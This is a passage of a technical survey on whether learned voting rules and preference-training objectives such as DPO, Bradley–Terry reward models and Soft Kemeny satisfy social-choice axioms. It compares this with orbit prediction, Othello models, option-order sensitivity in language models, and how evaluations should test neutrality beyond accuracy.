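Holliday and colleagues also trained models to see whether the calculated violations occur in practice. For each profile where the theory predicts a noticeable change, they trained a separate small set of added weights. With DPO, 65 of the 67 predicted involvement violations appeared in the trained models. Models trained with NLHF matched the theory less closely and showed fewer of the predicted violations.

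In the imitation experiments, the violations came from inaccuracy. A network trained to copy Plurality violates neutrality only because it makes errors. By contrast, the exact optimum of DPO violates involvement, so a model that fits the DPO objective better will reproduce the violation more closely.

Imitation errors and flawed objectives need different remedies. More data, a larger network or longer training can bring an imitation closer to a rule that satisfies the axiom. With DPO or NLHF, the developer has to change the objective or its settings, for example by raising τ to protect monotonicity. The tests also have to differ, because a perfect fit to the DPO objective is no evidence that the result satisfies involvement. Imitation can have a flawed target too, since even a perfect copy of Borda violates the Condorcet principle.

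### Generalising between similar answers

In the formal analysis, training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a real language model, learning that x is better than y can also change the probability of a third answer, z, that resembles one of them. Holliday and colleagues leave this out to isolate the effect of combining people's preferences. When they trained Qwen2.5 on 154 profiles together, the results departed further from the theory than when they trained it on one profile at a time, especially where the theory predicted a large change. Ordinary training covers many prompts at once, so its violation rates could be higher or lower than the calculated ones.

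A simple way of generalising across answers can itself break an axiom. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its features, so answers with similar features must receive similar scores. With unrestricted scores, Bradley–Terry training satisfies the Pareto principle, as Borda does. The paper proves that with weighted sums, Bradley–Terry training can score b above a even when every voter prefers a. The proof covers convex losses in general, including the other commonly used ones.

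In a version of their example, each answer has two features. Answer a has the values (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). Two-thirds of the voters weight the features by 1 and 4, so they rank a > b > c. The other third weight them by −1 and 0, so they rank c > b > a. The best-fitting weights for the reward model are about 0.47 and 0, so the second feature has no effect on its scores.

Now suppose each answer has a near-duplicate. The duplicate of c, c′, has ε less of the first feature and ε/2 more of the second. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the first because −ε + 4 × ε/2 = ε is positive and the second because it dislikes the first feature. The duplicates of a and b each have ε less of the first feature only. If ε is small, the duplicates barely change the best-fitting weights, because misordering two nearly identical answers adds little to the loss and the contested comparisons between a,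 b and c determine the weights. As a result, c′ scores about 0.47ε less than c.

The violation here comes from the loss and the limited reward model together. A more flexible model could order these particular answers correctly. But Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the Pareto principle can still fail for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree, and for networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units.

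Large groups of human voters are rarely unanimous, which limits how often such violations can arise. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the Pareto principle more relevant when the "voters" are a few written standards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and every pair of answers is compared on each standard. A violation would then mean that the reward model gives the higher score to an answer that is worse by every standard. They also show that, under some further assumptions, weighted sums can satisfy the principle if the training comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared answers are equally far apart. A developer could try to approach these conditions by choosing which answers to compare.

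Ge and colleagues propose a different repair, which fills the ranking from the top down. At each place, it chooses the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of feature weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. If every voter's ranking comes from a set of feature weights, the method satisfies the Pareto principle. It also matches the majority's preference on every pair whenever some set of weights can.

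In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop the assumption about the voters. They add a small adjustment to each answer's weighted sum, so that the scores satisfy both axioms as far as majority cycles permit. A new answer has no adjustment, so its score is the weighted sum alone. On real preference data, their weighted sum had 16 percent fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so most of the violations remained. They also note a correctable error in the proof by Ge and colleagues.

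### Designing a loss for a chosen rule

Changing the loss can change the voting rule. Holliday and colleagues describe a modified version of an existing method, IPO, whose exact optimum is proportional Borda and therefore satisfies all the axioms they test. On complete rankings, IPO already produces proportional Borda, but it divides the scores by the number of voters, so a new voter who ranks x first can reduce x's lead over a particular rival. The modified loss avoids this by using total scores. But it still favours b in the five-voter profile if the answers start out equally probable, so it does not guarantee that a majority's favourite wins.

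*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) targets two rules that elect a majority's favourite, Copeland and Kemeny. Its Soft Kemeny loss rises smoothly from near 0, when the scores clearly agree with a voter's comparison, to near 1, when they clearly contradict it. As this transition becomes steeper, the total loss approaches the number of disagreements, which is what Kemeny minimises.

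The argument for Soft Copeland is weaker. This loss also levels off once the scores clearly favour one answer, and it adds a penalty on large differences between scores. But the average loss still gives more weight to a pair on which voters split 90 to 10 than to one on which they split 60 to 40, whereas Copeland counts each as one victory. If the transition is very steep and the penalty negligible, the loss again counts disagreements, which leads to Kemeny. If the penalty is very strong, the scores become proportional to Borda's. An and colleagues offer a theorem as the link to Copeland, but it counts victories by the learned scores, while Copeland counts them by the voters' majorities.

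In simulations with five, seven and nine alternatives, Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were clear. Copeland and Kemeny both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so we cannot use such cases to distinguish the two rules. Bradley–Terry training often failed to elect the Condorcet winner in the simulations, whereas Soft Kemeny always elected it, so the choice of loss does matter.

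These simulations gave every alternative its own independently adjustable score, so they did not test generalisation between similar answers. An and colleagues say that Kemeny satisfies the Pareto principle even when the scores are weighted sums of features, but Ge and colleagues show that Kemeny violates it in that setting. Neither new loss is convex, so training can settle on scores far from the best ones. An and colleagues make no claim about whether training finds the optimum, and did not train a language model with either loss.

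## Accuracy and principle in other learned systems

Like an election, preference training combines people's rankings. Some other learned systems have no voters, but researchers have similarly asked whether a model that gives the right answers also follows the principle behind them. The closest studies differ from the voting experiments in how exact the principle is and how directly it constrains the model's outputs.

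### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

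Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. A separate program searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

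This comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the transformer had little information about the mass, while the other method received it directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true force values from each test system in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals more about both masses, and the formula was again wrong.

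Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, in a simpler setting with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, they could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could recover the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

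The model with the longer history predicted better, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that fits ellipses over the one that represents forces. However, a network does not necessarily use the information that a researcher can recover from its activity. Liu and colleagues' result also does not directly test whether their models would learn Newton's law from a few examples, which is what the original experiment measured.

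Newton's law is as exact as any voting axiom, but it constrains a model's outputs differently. A model can predict every orbit correctly by fitting ellipses, without ever computing a force, so the orbit result is about how well the model's knowledge transfers to a new task. The voting result is about errors in the original task, because a network that violates neutrality while copying Plurality must elect the wrong candidates in some elections.

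Vafa and colleagues' experiment with the board game Othello tests something closer to a cross-profile axiom. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that tracks the board should treat those sequences alike. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, and each network's top-rated move was legal more than 99 percent of the time. They then trained each network further on small sets of examples in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1, and checked whether it gave the same label to new sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect, the networks scored between 0.56 and 0.70. The transformer scored 0.70, about the same as a transformer with no prior training on Othello.

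Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some pieces wrong but still implied the correct legal moves. Training on moves does little to make a network distinguish such boards, just as training on winners does little to make it consistent when candidates exchange names.

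### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compared how well seven language models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology with how well they use them. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time, which the paper reports as a 55 percent failure rate because its scale counts guessing as 100 percent.

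Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a good exam result is weaker evidence about what else they can do. Readers could similarly overestimate a voting network from its accuracy score, because a person with the same score would almost certainly know that the candidates' names are irrelevant.

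Some of the concepts, such as Pareto optimality and strict dominance, have formal definitions in game theory, but people can reasonably disagree about whether two words form a slant rhyme or whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be disagreements with the person who labelled the example. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but they give no failure rate for people on the same tasks.

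Their test of self-consistency needs no answer key because, like a neutrality test, it compares a model's outputs with one another. A model produces an example or a counterexample of a concept, then classifies what it produced in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent. The large difference between two models from the same company shows that such inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models. Both models are too old for these rates to describe current ones.

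### Language models that apply a voting rule

Language models can also combine people's preferences directly, using exact rules. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four small models the ratings of 2 to 8 people for 5 to 50 items and told them which rule to apply. One such rule picks the item with the highest total rating. Another, called least misery, picks the item whose lowest rating is highest. The best model, Phi-4, was right 83 percent of the time. It was nearly perfect with up to 80 ratings, but its accuracy fell with 100 or more.

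Accuracy also depended on how the prompt arranged the ratings. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53 percent of the time when the prompt listed them item by item and 24 percent when it listed them person by person. Both prompts contained the same information, so a correct program for the rule would give the same answer to both. The accuracy measure was generous, because it counted any one of several tied winners as correct.

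Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested three more recent models on choices between five options for two people. Du selected cases in which the highest total and least misery pick different options. In one case, the first person rates options A to E at 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rates them at 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. C has the highest total, 10, but the first person rates it at only 1. D has a total of 8 and is the only option that both people rate at 4 or more.

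When Du named the rule, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When no rule was named, they usually picked an option anyway, and their choices differed widely:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when told the rule (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chose the highest total, random ratings (%) | 95.5 | 43.9 | 59.2 |
| Chose the highest total, real film ratings (%) | 55.6 | 26.9 | 60.9 |
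| Changed the choice when given an identical prompt again (%) | 8.0 | 20.4 | 10.0 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence of progress since 2025 than it looks, because each trial involved only ten ratings and Phi-4 was already nearly perfect at that size. With 500 trials for each model, the true error rate could also be as high as 0.6 percent.

The last row of the table raises a more basic problem, because a voting rule assigns one set of winners to each profile, and a model that gives different answers to the same prompt is not applying such a rule. This variation also makes neutrality harder to test, since an answer that changes after the options are renamed may reflect only ordinary variation. Du's repeated prompts provide a baseline for separating the two. When the same ratings were presented as a choice of restaurant, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer in 15.2 percent of cases, nearly twice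 its rate for an identical prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 20.0 percent of cases, with no visible increase over its usual variation.

We cannot rely on a model's explanations to learn which rule it followed. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), small models recommended ten items to groups of four people and explained their choices. With 75 items to choose from, Llama 3.1's recommendations were closer to the items with the highest total ratings than to the results of the three other rules compared. Yet about 75 percent of its explanations mentioned similarity between people or items, which plays no part in adding up ratings.

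### The order and names of the options

Neutrality has a close counterpart in multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer should not depend on the order or lettering of the options. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering the options changed language models' accuracy by roughly 13 to 75 percent, depending on the benchmark. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe a similar result from an experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which language models acted as voters. The order of the alternatives and the identification number given to each model both affected the votes.

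*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) studies decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single step. Reordering the options changed the answer more often when the prediction was more uncertain, and most changes were among the model's top three options. Adding options increased both the uncertainty and the effect of order. These results fit the suspicion that voting networks violate neutrality mainly in close elections, although they come from a different kind of model.

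A common remedy is to average the model's predictions over several orders of the options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes a method that uses only as many orders as there are options, so that each option takes each position once. If the user lists three options as abc, the method averages over abc, bca and cab. If the user lists them as acb, it averages over acb, cba and bac, none of which is in the first set. The average can therefore still depend on the order in which the user listed the options, even though each option takes every position. *Consider, Then Choose* found that one method of this type, with an added correction for position, did not prevent order effects.

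The paper's own method, Runoff, removes them. The model first scores each option separately, and Runoff puts the highest-scoring few in a standard order. The model then compares these few, with each placed in every position. It receives the same requests whatever order the user lists the options in, so that order can affect the result only if the model answers identical requests differently. Sorting the ballots before a voting network receives them guarantees anonymity for the same reason.

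As in voting, guaranteeing one principle does not guarantee the others. *Prism-1* (2026) considers Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio between two options' probabilities not to depend on the other options available. If a is twice as probable as b, it must still be twice as probable when c is added. Two earlier methods ignore the order of the options but still violate this axiom, because the model processes all the options together before choosing. *Prism-1* presents a method that ignores order and satisfies the axiom. Arrow's theorem does not apply here, because the model scores options and does not combine voters' rankings.

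### Predicting the winner or running the rule's program

A language model can write a short program that counts first places and run it on the ballots, rather than predict the winner of an election itself. If the program is correct, it satisfies every axiom that Plurality satisfies, even if the model would be unreliable at counting the ballots itself. People can also read the program or prove it correct for all profiles, which is rarely possible for a network with millions of weights.

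The program will also reproduce any flaw that the model writes into it. Python's standard max function returns the first of several tied entries, so a carelessly written program breaks every tie in favour of the candidate listed first. The model must also copy the ballots into the program accurately, and mistakes at that stage could depend on the candidates' names or the order of the ballots. Finally, someone has to choose the rule, and Du's results suggest that a model left to choose could write a flawless program for one rule on one occasion and for a different rule on another.

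*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives a language model a ranking of the candidates, everyone else's ballots and one of five voting rules, and asks for a ballot. An exact program tries every ballot the model could have cast and records which ones would have produced a better result for it. The paper gives reference scores for simple strategies but no results for language models. The programs break ties by a fixed order of the candidates, so they are neutral only if a test that renames the candidates also renames them in that order.

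### Whether rare violations matter

Someone who only wants to predict election results may reasonably ignore a few violations of neutrality, because breaking an axiom does not make a wrong prediction any less accurate.

Two equally accurate networks can treat the candidates differently. Suppose both copy majority rule with two candidates and 77 voters, and make mistakes only when a single vote decides the election, which happens 18 percent of the time under impartial culture. The first network is wrong in half of these close elections, favouring a as often as b. The second elects a in all of them. Both networks are 91 percent accurate, but a wins 50 percent of all elections under the first and 59 percent under the second. For multiple-choice questions, *Bits or permutations?* separately measures how often reordering the options changes the answer and how unevenly the changed answers are spread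 across the letters.

Rare violations also become more common when somebody looks for them. An official with reliable polls and control over how the candidates are numbered might try 50 numberings and choose the most convenient. With the network in the opening case, the official could change the result in about one election in five, at least twice as often as a single random renaming would, though not always in favour of a particular candidate. Drawing the numbers by lot would prevent this and give all candidates the same chance of benefiting, but a candidate might still lose because of the draw.

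Designers of learned auctions often want to ensure that no bidder gains by misreporting what an item is worth to them. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, training programs estimate the largest possible gain by searching for profitable false bids, and a poor search underestimates it. An auction can then seem safe during training even though a more thorough search would find a profitable false bid. Voters could use similar methods to choose their ballots. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to find ballots that would improve the result for one voter. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that large enough networks learned to do so under every rule in that study.

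### Known failures and unknown ones

Those networks were manipulating ordinary voting rules, which supports another defence of learned rules, namely that established rules are flawed too. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a single-winner rule uses no chance, has no dictator and can elect any of three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Arrow's theorem leads to a similar conclusion about independence. It would be unreasonable to reject a network for failing requirements that no acceptable rule can meet.

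But people know in advance how an established rule can fail, and they can prove limits on its failures. Borda sometimes passes over the Condorcet winner, but it never elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. With n voters and m candidates, the average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2. A candidate who loses all m − 1 contests has the support of fewer than n/2 voters in each, so her score is below average and she cannot have the highest. A town that adopts Borda can debate whether it accepts the first failure, knowing that the second will not happen. If the town adopts a 95 percent accurate copy instead, the accuracy score does not rule out either failure.

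This argument is weaker for very small elections. With three candidates and seven voters, a researcher can run a network on all 279,936 profiles and list every violation. The network's failures are then as well known as Borda's, although the list may be much harder to explain to voters.

### Whether larger models will close the gap

A perfect copy of a voting rule would satisfy every axiom that the rule satisfies, so the practical question is how much accuracy is enough. *Bits or permutations?* cites an experiment by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four commercial language models and could detect a preference for certain positions only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, too few answers changed for a preference to show. This is encouraging, but only for questions the models find easy, because harder ones would bring the same models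 back into the range where order matters. *Consider, Then Choose* also found that simply adding options makes a model more uncertain.

Higher accuracy does not always bring a model closer to the principle either. In the orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues, the models that predicted best were not the ones that represented forces most clearly. For voting networks, the bounds on neutrality violations are wide even at 99 percent accuracy. Larger models may well respect neutrality better than the small networks that Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested, but researchers will have to test this on elections with the candidates renamed, because higher accuracy could not confirm it.

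### What an evaluation should report besides accuracy

An evaluation should report accuracy separately for cases where rival rules disagree, as Burka and colleagues did for Condorcet and Borda winners and as Du did for two ways of combining ratings. These cases can be rare in a random sample. Under impartial culture with up to five alternatives, Borda and Copeland elect different winners in about 14 percent of elections, so collecting 400 disagreements takes about 2,800 profiles. Borda and Black's rule disagree in only 4.9 percent, so collecting 400 takes about 8,200. The sample should also include close elections with many voters, where mistakes are most likely and most disputed.

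The evaluation should then present relabelled versions of the same case and state how many it tried. Testing one random relabelling per case estimates how often a random change of names alters the result. Testing many and counting the cases in which at least one alters the result comes closer to measuring what a determined person could exploit. Reporting which candidates or positions gain from the changes would reveal any consistent bias. If the model's answers vary between runs, the evaluation also needs to repeat identical inputs to separate that variation from the effect of relabelling. The results apply only to the version of the model that the researchers tested.

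The evaluation should report guarantees separately from test results. For each axiom, the developer should state whether the design ensures it, whether the guarantee covers the final step of choosing a winner and breaking ties, and which election sizes it covers. A design that ignores the order of the ballots also makes complete testing easier. With seven voters and three candidates, there are only 792 distinct collections of ballots, so a developer can check every one under all six ways of labeling the candidates.

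As elections grow, complete testing soon becomes impossible, and only a proof can cover every case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes tools that Curry and colleagues developed in 2020 to verify, after training, how much a bidder could gain by lying to a learned auction. These tools work only in restricted settings. Until similar tools exist for learned voting rules, a developer who needs neutrality in every election can build it into the network's design or run the rule's own program.
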